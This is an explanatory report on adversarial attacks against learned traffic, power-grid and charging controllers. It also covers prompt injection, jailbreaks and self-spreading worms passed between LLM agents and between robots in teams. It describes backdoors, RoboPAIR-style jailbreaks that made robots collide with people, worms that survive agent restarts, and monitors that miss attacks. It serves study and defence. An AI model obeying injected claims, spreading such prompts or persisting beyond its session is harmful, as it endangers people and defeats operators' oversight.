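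reward = (W₁ − W₂) / 200 + (Q₁ − Q₂) / 40

W is the total waiting time, in seconds, of the vehicles at the front of each lane, and Q is the number of vehicles in the queues. The subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the decision. The reward for a green light that reduces W by 20 seconds and Q by four vehicles is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Training adjusts the model's weights towards decisions that lead to higher rewards over time.

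The experiment simulated one real junction in Cologne, where the controller chose between eight combinations of green lights every ten seconds. With honest reports, vehicles waited an average of 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. The attacker could only exaggerate the queue on one of the four approach roads, by up to ten vehicles in each of its two lanes. The table shows how much different kinds of knowledge helped:

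| Attacker's method | Knowledge of the controller | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 5.3 s |
| Random exaggeration | None | 9.8 s |
| Largest allowed exaggeration every time | None | 17.5 s |
| Reports planned with an imitation of the controller | Its past decisions, seen from one road | 15.4 s |
| Reports planned with the controller's weights | Full | 17.0 s |

An attacker who knew nothing about the controller did as much harm as one who knew its weights, because the only useful false report was one that claimed a longer queue, and an attacker could work that out without inside knowledge. An attacker with full access did far more damage (56 seconds) only when they could also falsify reports from every road, which one vehicle at the roadside couldn't do.

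Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the reporting channel the controller relies on, not in the controller itself. Keeping the weights secret would not have helped. A city would need to check the reports, for example by rejecting any that show a queue growing faster than vehicles could arrive.

Drivers on the other roads bore nearly all of the delay. In the attack with the imitation model, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's road and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. A driver could therefore have a selfish reason to send false reports.

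The main experiment used one of the more vulnerable controllers. Across five others trained in the same way, the imitation attack raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Even the worst result in the table is less than half the wait under the fixed timetable, so switching the lights to that timetable during an attack would have made the delays worse. The attacker would need only one set of credentials if a single device reports the whole queue, but more if the system counts individually verified vehicles.

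An older study, *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021), simulated 493 vehicles across a network of 30 junctions in Monaco. Thirty of the vehicles worked together, and each could pose as up to ten vehicles. They learned when to do this to shorten their own journeys. Their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2 seconds, while the average for the other vehicles rose from 25.3 seconds to 40.9 seconds.

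As in Cologne, a crude strategy did nearly as well. When the 30 vehicles always claimed to be ten, the others waited 37.6 seconds, compared with 40.9 under the learned strategy. Results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance. The learned strategy also took about 3,000 simulated sessions to develop, while the crude one needs no training. Qu and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 sessions could take at least a year on real roads.

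### How one car's braking travels backwards

In dense traffic, physical coupling can turn one car's braking into a jam. Suppose cars are driving 11 m apart at 4 m per second, and one of them brakes. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, having travelled another 6 m, and so starts braking 5 m behind where the first car did. The next driver starts another 5 m back. The place where cars start braking therefore moves backwards at about 12 km/h, even though every car is moving forwards.

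Whether this wave grows depends on how hard each driver brakes. If everyone slows down by 10% more than the car in front, a drop of 1 m per second becomes 2.6 m per second after ten cars, and soon somebody has to stop. With 10% less, the drop shrinks to about 0.35 m per second. People tend to brake too hard because they react late and have to make up for the lost distance.

*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes two field experiments on circular tracks. In one, by Sugiyama and colleagues, drivers tried to keep a constant speed, but small variations grew into waves of stopping and starting. In the other, Stern and colleagues removed such waves by controlling just one car.

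Wang and colleagues then studied the effect of a backdoor in the model controlling that car. They simulated 21 cars on a 230 m ring, one of them controlled by a model trained to smooth the traffic. The trigger was a particular combination of the controlled car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. An attacker driving the car in front could create this combination by slowing down a little.

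Without the trigger, the altered model smoothed traffic almost as well as the original. When the trigger appeared, it made the car brake sharply where the original would have accelerated gently, then speed up a few seconds later. About 25 seconds after the first braking, traffic waves had returned to the whole ring and some cars had come to a standstill. In another version, the backdoor made the car accelerate into the one in front, which caused a crash in all 20 runs and stopped all traffic on the ring.

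A ring exaggerates the problem because waves keep circulating, whereas on an open road a wave may fade when it reaches a gap in the traffic. This ring was also crowded enough for waves to form without any attack, so the backdoor mostly removed the benefit of the controlled car. The crash is more worrying because a blocked lane holds up traffic on any road.

Collisions can also involve cars that nobody attacked. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulated a *platoon*, a line of connected cars that follow each other automatically, and fed false inputs to three of them. The eighth car could no longer detect any vehicle ahead, so it accelerated as if it were leading the platoon. Within five seconds it hit the seventh, which had received no false input.

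### Spread beyond the first victim

On real roads, the effects of an attack can spread to other cars through both physical coupling and radio messages. Gaber and colleagues included both in a simulation of 1,870 vehicles over an hour of traffic, with 76 variations of false message. Some vehicles ran software that adjusted their speed in response to messages about the car ahead, emergency braking or a possible collision at a junction. The researchers don't describe this software as a trained model, so the study is evidence about false messages more than about manipulated AI.

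The researchers recorded a sequence in which a car reacted to a false message and then sent an accurate message about its new movement, which influenced a second car. The second car did not need to receive a false message to be affected. Security software that looked only for false messages would find the first one and miss the rest of the chain. This one sequence shows that such a chain can happen, but not how often it does or how far the effects usually spread.

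Among these studies, the ring, the platoon and this simulation showed effects passing from a manipulated vehicle to another. Qu and colleagues measured delays across a network, but their averages don't show whether congestion spread from junctions that received false reports to those that didn't. The Cologne experiment measured delays to many drivers but had only one junction, and Saleh and colleagues leave spread between signals to future work. The CARLA runs measured only the victim's braking, but when a car stops without cause on a busy street, as driverless cars in service have done, the outcome also depends on the traffic behind it.

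The simulations also differ in how much they favour the attacker. The false lane change needed only one malicious car, whereas Gaber and colleagues made 20% of all vehicles malicious. They also switched off message security, which would have kept out attackers without valid credentials. The simulator's usual check for a safe following speed was disabled while a car was following a command from its message software. A real car with an independent emergency brake might avoid some of the simulated crashes.

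## Power-grid studies of misled forecasts, controllers and appliances

Machines on a power grid are more tightly linked than cars on a road. When a power station stops, every generator on the same grid slows down within seconds. Grids also have automatic protections that work without any trained model. Whether a simulated attack causes a blackout often depends on which of these protections the researchers included.

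### Balance, frequency and line limits

Power lines store no electricity, so generators have to supply as much as customers are using at every moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down. Their speed sets the grid's *frequency*, the number of cycles the current completes per second, normally 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. At first, the frequency drops at this rate:

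fall in Hz per second = f × shortfall / (2 × H)

Here f is the normal frequency, and the shortfall is a fraction of the generators' total capacity. H is the grid's *inertia*, the number of seconds the spinning machines could supply their full output from their stored energy alone. With H = 5, a sudden shortfall of 5% makes the frequency of a 60 Hz grid fall by 60 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.3 Hz per second. Halving the inertia doubles the rate. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy spinning parts, so a grid that relies on them usually has less time to react.

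Soltan, Mittal and Poor explain in *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) that controllers on the generators raise output within seconds. The controllers can use only the spare capacity of generators that are already running, called the *spinning reserve*. Over the next few minutes, a second layer of control brings the frequency back to normal. If the reserve is too small, *automatic load shedding* disconnects blocks of customers to restore the balance. In North America, the first stage of load shedding usually starts at about 59.5 Hz or lower.

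A *protective relay* detects dangerous conditions and opens a circuit breaker. Relays disconnect generators when the frequency is far enough from normal to damage them. They also disconnect lines carrying enough power to overheat. This protects the line but shifts its load to other lines, as in the earlier three-line example.

### From a wrong temperature to too few generators

Large generators can take hours to start, so operators decide the day before which ones to run. They base the decision on forecast demand, which depends strongly on temperature because people use electricity for heating and cooling.

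Suppose tomorrow's demand will be 9,000 MW and the operator keeps a reserve of 3% of the forecast. An ordinary forecasting error of 1.5% is 135 MW, which the reserve covers. If an attacker lowers the forecast to 8,000 MW, the operator may schedule only 8,240 MW including the reserve. The grid would then be 760 MW short unless other generators could start in time.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, simulated this with Swiss demand data. Their attacker left the forecasting model alone and altered the temperature forecasts that the operator obtained from an online weather service. Both methods were black-box: the attacker either developed the attack on a similar model or queried the real one with slightly different temperatures to see which way the forecast moved. No temperature changed by more than 4°F (about 2°C). The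 table shows the average forecasting error for three kinds of neural network:

| Forecasting model | Honest temperatures | Attack developed on a similar model | Attack developed by querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with longer memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The "similar model" had the same training data as the real one, which favoured the attacker. Chen and colleagues note that training the similar model on less or different data could weaken the attack.

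The false forecasts were then used to run a simplified power system with seven generators. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator ran more generators than necessary. On some days, this added four to five times the system's normal hourly running cost. Lowering the forecast did more harm. Over ten weeks, the scheduled generators couldn't meet demand on 27% of days with one method and 31% with the other, so some customers would have lost power. On at least 86% of days, the generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow demand. In one example, a 1,500 MW generator stayed off on a day when it was needed.

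These percentages are hard to apply to a real grid. The published table has no row for forecasts made without the attack, so it doesn't show how many of the failures the attack caused. The simulated operator also couldn't import power or start another generator once the day had begun. A real operator would see demand running above the forecast all morning and could often do both. But the simulation also had no line limits, and Chen and colleagues expect such constraints to make the damage worse.

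Even so, a shortage of this kind develops over hours and ends in a planned power cut rather than a cascade. It would be more serious if neighbouring operators relied on the same weather service, because one set of altered temperatures could then leave all of them short on the same evening, with none able to export power to the others (a common-cause failure).

Later work has concentrated on the obstacles an attacker faces. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that an altered image only has to fool a person and a model, whereas altered grid data must also obey physical laws and pass the utility's error checks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), from an engineering task force, describes electricity price forecasts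 that give a range of likely values instead of a single number, so that data outside the range can set off an alarm. The same idea could help with demand forecasts, although an attacker who changes temperature data by only a few degrees may stay within the range. Comparing two independent weather services would be a simpler check.

### Controllers that learned to run a grid

A learned controller changes the grid directly, whereas a forecast only informs an operator's decisions. None of the experiments below used a working grid, but some of the controllers came from Learning to Run a Power Network, a public competition to write programs that keep a simulated grid running. The controllers learn by trial and error, like the traffic-light controllers in Cologne. When a line is close to its limit, they can change how lines are connected at a substation or adjust the generators.

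Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained a second program to defeat two of the winners. Every 50 steps, or about four hours of simulated time, it could disconnect one line. The researchers let it choose from only about a sixth of the lines and excluded any whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. A run lasted up to 864 steps of five minutes each, or three days. This is how long the grid stayed up on average:

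| Lines disconnected | KAIST controller | PARL controller |
|---|---|---|
| None by an attacker | 738 steps (62 hours) | 864 steps (72 hours) |
| Chosen at random | 55 steps (5 hours) | 104 steps (9 hours) |
| Chosen by the trained adversary | 35 steps (3 hours) | 7 steps (35 minutes) |

The two controllers ran different grids, so figures can be compared only within a column. Random cuts did nearly as much damage to the KAIST controller as well-chosen ones, so the problem was mostly that it handled the loss of any line badly. The PARL controller survived random cuts for longer, but the adversary often needed only one cut to cause a blackout.

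In this experiment, the attacker changed the grid, not the model, and the controller received accurate readings throughout. The results therefore show how the controller behaves in situations its training rarely included, not how easily someone could fool it. Human operators prepare for these situations by running the grid so that it can lose any one line without overloading the others.

Keeping the controller secret wouldn't have helped much. An adversary trained against the KAIST controller also cut the survival time of another team's controller, NANYANG, from 451 steps to 98, because the adversary had learned which lines mattered. The KAIST controller fell from 790 steps to 18 in the same tests, so it outlasted NANYANG in normal conditions but failed sooner under attack. A competition that scores controllers only in normal conditions would not reveal this.

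Pan and colleagues then continued training the KAIST controller while the adversary attacked it. Afterwards, it lasted an average of 333 steps (about 28 hours) under attack before failing, up from 46, and completed all 864 steps when nobody attacked. A controller trained against random cuts lasted only 24 steps against the trained adversary. The researchers did not let the adversary adapt to the improved controller, which they left to future work.

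In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested an attack that does fool the controller. They simulated a local network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. A learned controller adjusted inverters, batteries and other equipment once an hour to keep the voltage within 5% of normal. A white-box attacker altered the voltage readings so that the controller would choose a bad setting.

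Over 1,200 simulated hours, voltages went outside the limits 650 times without an attack and 5,437 times under the stronger of two attacks. A controller trained against the stronger attack had no violations under either one. A controller trained only against the weaker attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the stronger one.

The attacker could shift each reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage, twice the deviation the controller was supposed to allow. Comparing neighbouring meters might expose a false reading that large. The study counted violations without simulating their effects on equipment, so it doesn't show whether any would have cut off a customer. As with the competition controller, the perfect score applies only to the kinds of attack tested, so someone who altered other readings, such as the charge of the batteries, might still succeed.

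### Charging stations that share one model

The voltage study covered only a local network. In *PHANTOM*, Haider, Chakrabortty and colleagues (2025) simulated six local networks together with the high-voltage grid that supplies them. Each local network had ten electric-car charging stations with capacities of 0.2 to 1 MW. All 60 stations used copies of one model, which set the charging power ten times a second. The researchers describe this as federated learning, but the attack didn't involve the training.

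The attacker sent the model false readings that could overstate a car's battery charge by up to 10% and understate local voltage by 2% and demand by 10% to 15%. One learning program chose which stations to attack and for how long, and another chose the size of the false values. The attack combines two of the three routes. The stations share a model and therefore a weakness, and the resulting swings in demand reach the high-voltage grid through physical coupling. The third route is absent because no station passes bad data to another.

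Locally, the attack made voltages and demand fluctuate, charging take longer and queues grow. Its effect on the wider grid depended on which detector checked the readings:

| Detector | Largest change in grid frequency |
|---|---|
| None | 0.036 Hz |
| Fixed limits on values and how fast they change | 0.0025 Hz |
| Neural network trained on normal readings | 0.001 Hz |

The 0.036 Hz dip is too small to be the severe stress approaching critical thresholds that Haider and colleagues describe. On a 60 Hz grid, the frequency would still be 59.964 Hz, less than a tenth of the way to the point where load shedding usually starts. The study's own limits allow variations of up to 0.5 Hz. The attacker eventually learned to avoid the neural-network detector completely, but training took about five times as long and the attack had less effect. A detector can therefore be useful even if it never raises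 an alarm, because the attacker has to keep the false values small to avoid it.

Sixty stations are few for a national grid. A larger fleet might do more damage, but the simulation doesn't show how the effect would grow with the number of stations. The researchers also built a small physical charger and showed that an attacker on the same network could read and change its messages, but they didn't try the learned attack on it. The charger used an older version of the standard charging-station protocol, without the encryption that newer versions offer. With proper encryption, the attacker would first have to break into a station or the management system.

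### One unstable inverter out of five

An *inverter* converts direct current from a solar panel or battery into the alternating current that a grid uses. Its control software reacts to the local voltage, and under certain conditions this can amplify a disturbance instead of damping it. An operator normally sends each inverter commands that set how much power to supply or absorb. In *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for commands within the permitted range that would make a small local grid unstable.

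The test connected five real controllers to a computer that emulated the electrical equipment in real time. This is more realistic than a pure simulation because the control software ran on actual processors. The attacker used a neural network to help predict how each inverter would behave at settings that nobody had measured. The inverters contained no trained model.

The attacker used one inverter to take measurements and sent the worst command it could find to each of the other four in turn. Three of these commands reduced the grid's stability without causing a failure. The fourth started oscillations at 5.42 Hz that spread to the whole local grid, even though the inverter that received it had only 10 kVA of the total 180 kVA capacity. The same kind of attack on the 100 kVA inverter failed, so protecting only the largest inverters would have left the grid vulnerable.

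For these comparisons, Zhen and colleagues switched off the protections and limiters to watch the oscillations develop. The experiment therefore shows that a permitted command can make this grid unstable, but not that customers would lose power. A relay might have disconnected the unstable inverter at once, with little effect on the rest, or disconnected healthy ones too. The attacker also needed extensive access, including control of one inverter, detailed measurements from the others and the ability to change their commands.

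If a trained model chose the commands, someone who had manipulated it could produce the same result without intercepting any messages. A check that only compares commands with each inverter's limits would accept the manipulated model's commands. Zhen and colleagues recommend also checking how a command would affect grid stability before carrying it out.

### Hijacked appliances and the dispute over blackouts

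The largest claims about connected devices and power grids concern ordinary appliances such as air conditioners and water heaters, which use far more power than a hub or a lock. Many of them now connect to the internet. In 2018, Soltan, Mittal and Poor argued in *BlackIoT* that an attacker who switched enough of these appliances at the same moment could cause a large blackout. The study assumes that the attacker has already hijacked the appliances and can switch them directly, without manipulating a model. It therefore shows how many appliances switched together could affect a grid, but doesn't estimate how likely a faulty model is to switch them that way.

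A sudden jump in demand could cause this in two ways. A very large jump could pull the frequency down so far that relays disconnect the generators, and a blackout would follow within seconds. After a smaller jump, generators would automatically make up the difference and keep the frequency stable. But they wouldn't be the same generators that normally supply those customers, so power would take different paths through the grid. Some lines could then overload and disconnect, which could start a cascade. In either case, the attacker needs no access to the utility's own computers.

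The number of devices an attack needs depends on the grid and on how much power each device uses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the European grid could lose synchronisation, meaning that its generators would no longer turn in step, if malware raised the power use of more than 2.5 million infected computers. Computers use much less power than water heaters.

Soltan and colleagues also worked on a defence in which an operator sets the generators in advance so that no line would overload after a sudden change in demand. For a standard model of the New England grid, with 39 connection points, they calculated settings that could withstand a change of 8% anywhere in the grid. The settings cost 2% more than normal operation with one method and up to 6% more with a faster one. If operators tolerated brief overloads and corrected them within minutes, this small grid could withstand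 changes of up to 9.6%.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that the danger depends on how a grid's protections respond. They built a program that simulates cascading failures and the response of protective equipment, and applied it to a large regional grid in North America. They found that attacks on demand could still split the grid and force controlled load shedding, but that the protections let it withstand many kinds of attack without a complete blackout.

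The same simulated attack can end very differently depending on whether the simulation includes load shedding. Suppose a grid supplies 10,000 MW and has 600 MW in reserve, and hijacked appliances suddenly add 1,000 MW of demand. Even with the full reserve in use, the grid is 400 MW short. Without load shedding, the frequency keeps falling until relays disconnect generators, which worsens the shortage and soon leaves everyone without power. If load shedding disconnects 500 MW of customers, supply exceeds demand again and the grid survives with only a local power cut.

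Protections can also give the attacker a second opportunity. If the attacker turns all the appliances off again after the load shedding, generation exceeds demand by about 1,100 MW. The frequency rises, and relays may disconnect generators to protect them. Zografopoulos and colleagues consider attacks that respond to the frequency in this way especially dangerous on grids with low inertia. Such grids have become more common since 2018 as solar and wind power have replaced spinning generators, so the earlier results may underestimate the risk to some grids today.

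Both sides of the dispute agree on the physics. If the grid data is accurate, a simulation can reliably show whether a given change in demand would overload a given line. It is much less reliable at predicting what happens after the first few lines disconnect, because that depends on the settings of thousands of relays, whether they all work and what operators do. The task force reports a similar problem with attack detectors. Detectors tested with physical hardware are more dependable than those tested only in idealised models, which often fail when used with real protective equipment and exposed to noisy measurements and delays.

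### What a shared faulty model would have to do

A manipulated model would have to control enough power to have the effect of a hijacked fleet. On a grid with a demand of 10,000 MW, the 8% change that Soltan and colleagues considered is 800 MW, or about 533,000 water heaters of 1.5 kW each if all of them are off beforehand. If 40% are already running, the attacker needs about 889,000, because a heater that is already on can't add demand.

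The devices would also have to act at the same time. If the same number of heaters came on at random times over half an hour, demand would rise by about 27 MW per minute, which generators could follow easily. A shared flaw wouldn't synchronize the devices by itself, because even if every home had the example hub's model, each motion detector would produce a different input at a different time. The attacker would need a trigger that reaches every home at once, such as a backdoor that responds to a certain time of day, or a false electricity price or weather forecast sent to all the devices. Manipulating a single model on a central server would be simpler still, since it could send the same wrong command to every device.

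Finally, the attack would work only if the appliance's own controls didn't block it. A water heater's thermostat switches it off when the water is hot, whatever the model's output, and many air conditioners wait a few minutes before restarting to protect the compressor. A manufacturer could add protection cheaply by making each appliance wait a random time before following a remote command. This would turn a sudden jump in demand into a gradual rise, though it wouldn't correct the model's error.

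None of these studies has manipulated a model in a fleet of appliances and followed the result into a simulated grid with realistic protections. Attackers may also need to mislead fewer machines than before. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe an unplanned event in 2024 in which a grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand almost at once, equivalent to a million water heaters switching off together. Some data centres now adjust their work to the price of electricity, so a false price signal sent to a few dozen sites could shift as much demand as one sent to a very large number of homes.

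## Experiments with teams of robots run by language models

The cars, chargers and inverters in the traffic and grid simulations exchanged numbers, such as positions and voltages. Robots that plan with language models exchange sentences, which can contain permissions and reasons as well as measurements. For example, "the loading bay is clear, so you can go in" combines a fact with a permission, and the robot that receives it may be unable to check either.

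### How robots in a team share plans

A robot's language model receives text about its task and what its sensors detect, along with messages from its teammates. The model replies with an action from a fixed list, such as moving to a position or switching on a camera, and sometimes with a message to a teammate. Ordinary software turns the action into commands for the motors. The model can't invent new kinds of movement, but it can choose a permitted action in the wrong place, such as switching on the camera in a patient's room.

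Teams differ in who makes the plan:

- In a *direct* structure (DMAS in the research literature), each robot has its own model, and the robots take turns to talk until they have divided up the work.
- With an *initial central plan* (HMAS-1), a separate planner model proposes a plan, and the robots then adjust it by talking to each other.
- With *planner feedback* (HMAS-2), the robots don't talk to each other. They report to a central planner, which revises the plan and sends each robot its assignment.

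If the robots talk to each other, a false claim can reach a robot in a teammate's message, whereas with planner feedback it can reach a robot only in a revised plan.

### Earlier attacks on software agents and single robots

Researchers first created self-spreading prompts among software agents. Wang and Saxena describe Morris II, in which text hidden in an email made an AI email assistant leak data and forward the text to other assistants. A later attack, Prompt Infection, spread through messages between agents in the same system. *AgentWorm* describes a worm that a single message could start. It changed an agent's configuration to survive restarts, then passed itself to every new agent it encountered. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) could also spread between different agent programs because it hid in files they load automatically.

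In all of these attacks, the prompt spreads through the language model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes them from malware that uses a language model to choose targets and plan break-ins.

Other researchers attacked robots with *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. One program, RoboPAIR, searches for such inputs automatically. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it got robots to block emergency exits and deliberately collide with people. Like the backdoor in the planner that controlled a robot arm, these attacks affected one robot at a time.

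### An attacker who talks to one robot

*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a jailbreak could spread through a team of robots. The attack was black-box, and the attacker could talk to only one robot, the *entry robot*. Over several exchanges, the attacker gained that robot's cooperation and gave it a claim to pass on. The other robots received the claim as part of their normal coordination.

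The simulated robots had three tasks: patrolling a warehouse without leaving their zones, working in a hospital where they had to respect privacy, and escorting a robot with dangerous cargo. The study used three measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

*Obedience* is the share of accepted requests that the entry robot carried out:

obedience = requests accepted and carried out / requests accepted

Obedience is the share of accepted requests that the robot carries out, so refused requests don't count. If the attacker makes ten requests and the robot accepts four and carries out three, obedience is 0.75, although only three of the ten requests worked.

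*Infectiousness* is the average score of the other robots, each scored on the violations it committed out of those possible in its role. A violation counts for more if the claim reached the robot through a chain of others than if it came directly from the entry robot. An infectiousness of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the robots committed violations.

*Stealthiness* is the robots' own share of all messages:

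stealthiness = M / (A + M)

Here A is the number of messages from the attacker and M is the number between robots. Ten messages from the attacker and 40 between robots give a score of 0.8. The score measures how few messages the attacker had to send, not whether a guard or a monitoring program would notice the attack. It would rise if the robots sent each other more messages.

These are the results for the warehouse patrol, the only task on which Huang and colleagues report all five models:

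| Model | Rounds to compromise every robot | Obedience | Infectiousness | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.2 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 8.8 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.4 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The fastest attack, on Kimi-K2 in the escort task, compromised the whole team in an average of 3.0 rounds, with an obedience of 1.00. Across the three models tested on every task, median obedience was lower, at 0.73, and median infectiousness was 0.65. The highest infectiousness was 0.90, well above the next highest, 0.76.

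GPT-5.1 was the newest model tested, and its team was compromised in the fewest rounds on this task. Yet it had a perfect security score when the researchers gave it unsafe requests directly. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo matched that score on this task, so a buyer who tested one robot at a time would have rated those two the most secure of the five models. The result may not apply to current models, because laboratories have released several stronger ones since then.

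Huang and colleagues also traced 832 unsafe events to their sources. The entry robot triggered 38.5% of them directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 61.5%. In 10.3% of the events, the claim had passed through at least five steps. Disconnecting the entry robot after the first few rounds would therefore not have stopped the attack.

### The same attack in three team structures

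The first study covered only the direct structure. In August, the same group extended the work to all three structures in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper added a patrol with six robot dogs and three drones, and a task in which eight robot dogs matched items to carriers. It also added a stronger attacker, an insider who controls one of the robots and can send messages in its name. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3.

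For each task, the researchers listed the specific violations that could occur, such as a particular robot leaving its zone. The table shows what share of them did occur, averaged over the three models, when the robots' instructions included safety rules:

| Structure | Task | Outside attacker | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Warehouse patrol | 70% | 85% |
| Direct | Hospital | 51% | 93% |
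| Direct | Escort | 64% | 71% |
| Initial central plan | Patrol with drones | 88% | 40% |
| Initial central plan | Item matching | 23% | 37% |
| Planner feedback | Patrol with drones | 14% | 25% |
| Planner feedback | Item matching | 18% | 27% |

The attacks led to unsafe actions in all three structures, but planner feedback limited them most. In the patrol with drones, the outside attacker caused 88% of the possible violations when the robots could talk to each other and 14% when everything went through the planner. An outsider's claim also spread less often with planner feedback. The entry robot passed the claim on, and at least one other robot used it, in 30.4% of attempts with planner feedback, compared with 45.5% with an initial plan and 92.9% in the direct structure.

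Huang and colleagues also rank the direct structure as the most exposed, but the evidence for this ranking is weaker because they tested that structure on different tasks from the other two structures. The drone patrol may be harder or easier to disrupt than the hospital tasks, regardless of structure.

Damage also varied by task within the same structure. When teams started with a central plan, the outside attacker did far less damage in item matching than in the patrol. In item matching, robots had to inspect an item before handing it over, so a false claim could conflict with what they had found, whereas in the patrol a robot could act on a teammate's claim without checking it.

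No model was safest in every test. GPT-4o resisted the insider completely in the patrol task with an initial plan. But in the escort task, the outside attacker caused more than twice as many violations with GPT-4o as with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The paper's headline figures, a 97.8% success rate with an initial plan and 88.3% with planner feedback, are higher than those in the table. Both come from runs in which the researchers had removed the safety rules from the robots' instructions. The rules worked better against direct requests than against the spread of claims. They raised the average security score for a single robot from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100, but reduced the study's measure of unsafe action across the team by only 25% for an outside attacker and 30% for an insider.

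### Why a teammate's word gets past a refusal

A hospital porter who would never unlock a ward for a stranger may do it when a colleague says the ward manager has approved it. If the colleague only heard this from the stranger, the stranger has exploited the porter's trust in the colleague to get in. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted intermediary to use its authority on their behalf.

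The entry robot rewrites an outsider's claim as a progress report or a risk notice and sends it under its own name. The next robot receives a message in the usual format from a genuine teammate, with no sign that the claim came from outside the team. Under its safety rules, a robot must refuse unsafe requests, but a report that an area has been cleared doesn't look like a request. As with signed messages between cars, the robot can know who sent the report without knowing whether it is true.

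GPT-5.1's perfect score on direct requests fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because those requests also differed from the spreading attack in wording and length. A better test is to tell the receiving robot how well supported a claim is and see whether its behaviour changes. Huang and colleagues ran such a test with a claim-checking program called the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate.

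The gate examines each message before another robot or the planner uses it. It records the type of claim and looks for evidence, such as a local inspection or a verified record from the planner. It marks the claim as verified, unverified, contradicted or in need of a local check. The gate passes on verified messages unchanged and the rest with a warning that the claim does not prove that an area is clear or that somebody has given approval.

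| Structure and task | Attacker | Violation rate without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, warehouse patrol | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| Direct, warehouse patrol | Insider | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| Initial plan, patrol with drones | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Initial plan, patrol with drones | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Planner feedback, item matching | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% |
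| Planner feedback, item matching | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% |

On average, the violation rate fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. The gate blocked nothing, so the warnings must have changed how the robots acted. In two of the three structures, they repeated an outsider's claims slightly more often than before. The researchers suggest that a robot may mention a claim while noting that nobody has verified it.

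The evidence for the gate is still limited. All these tests used Qwen3, with one task per structure and three runs per condition. The study gives no figures for how the warnings affect honest teams, where a robot might waste time checking true reports. None of the tests included an attacker who knows about the gate and supplies false evidence. Even with the gate, an insider caused violations at a rate above 50% in two of the three structures.

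### One model that controls several robots

Huang and colleagues left out teams in which a single central model chooses every robot's actions, because those robots exchange no messages through which a claim could spread. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) found that harmful instructions can affect several robots in such teams too. The study tested prompt injection in a simulated kitchen, using GPT-4o-mini and a planning program called LLaMAR. At each step, the model receives every robot's observations in one request and replies with an action for each robot.

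The injected text entered either through the task instruction or through something a robot observed, such as a printed notice. One goal took two steps, breaking a mug and an egg. The other took four and ended with a knife inside a closed microwave. The table shows the average share of harmful steps that a single robot completed, for the three styles of wording tested on both goals:

| Where the text entered | Two-step goal | Four-step goal |
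|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | 57% | 45% |
| Observed text | 63% | 15% |

Where the text entered hardly mattered for the simple goal, but observed text worked much less well for the longer one. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this difference to LLaMAR's planner, which reads the task instruction and can build a sequence of steps from it. They also placed the observed text directly in the program's input. A real notice would probably work less often, because a camera would have to read it.

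They then put the text in the observations of only one robot in a team. When that robot was listed first in the request, the second robot carried out harmful actions in all five runs with two robots, and in three of five when the test was repeated. With three robots, each of the other two was affected in 60% of runs. When the text was in the last robot's observations, no other robot did anything harmful.

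The researchers say this happens because the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it reaches the last robot's observations. That can't be the full explanation, because a language model processes the whole request before it writes the first action. The model may instead tend to give extra work to robots further down the list. When the text was in the first robot's observations, the second robot performed an average of 2.0 harmful actions per run and the first only 0.6. A monitor that checked only for harmful actions would identify the second robot as the source, even though the text came in through the first.

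A monitor that checked only whether the team finished its own task would often miss the attack. In 13 of 30 runs in which a team was attacked, the robots completed both their own task and the attacker's goal.

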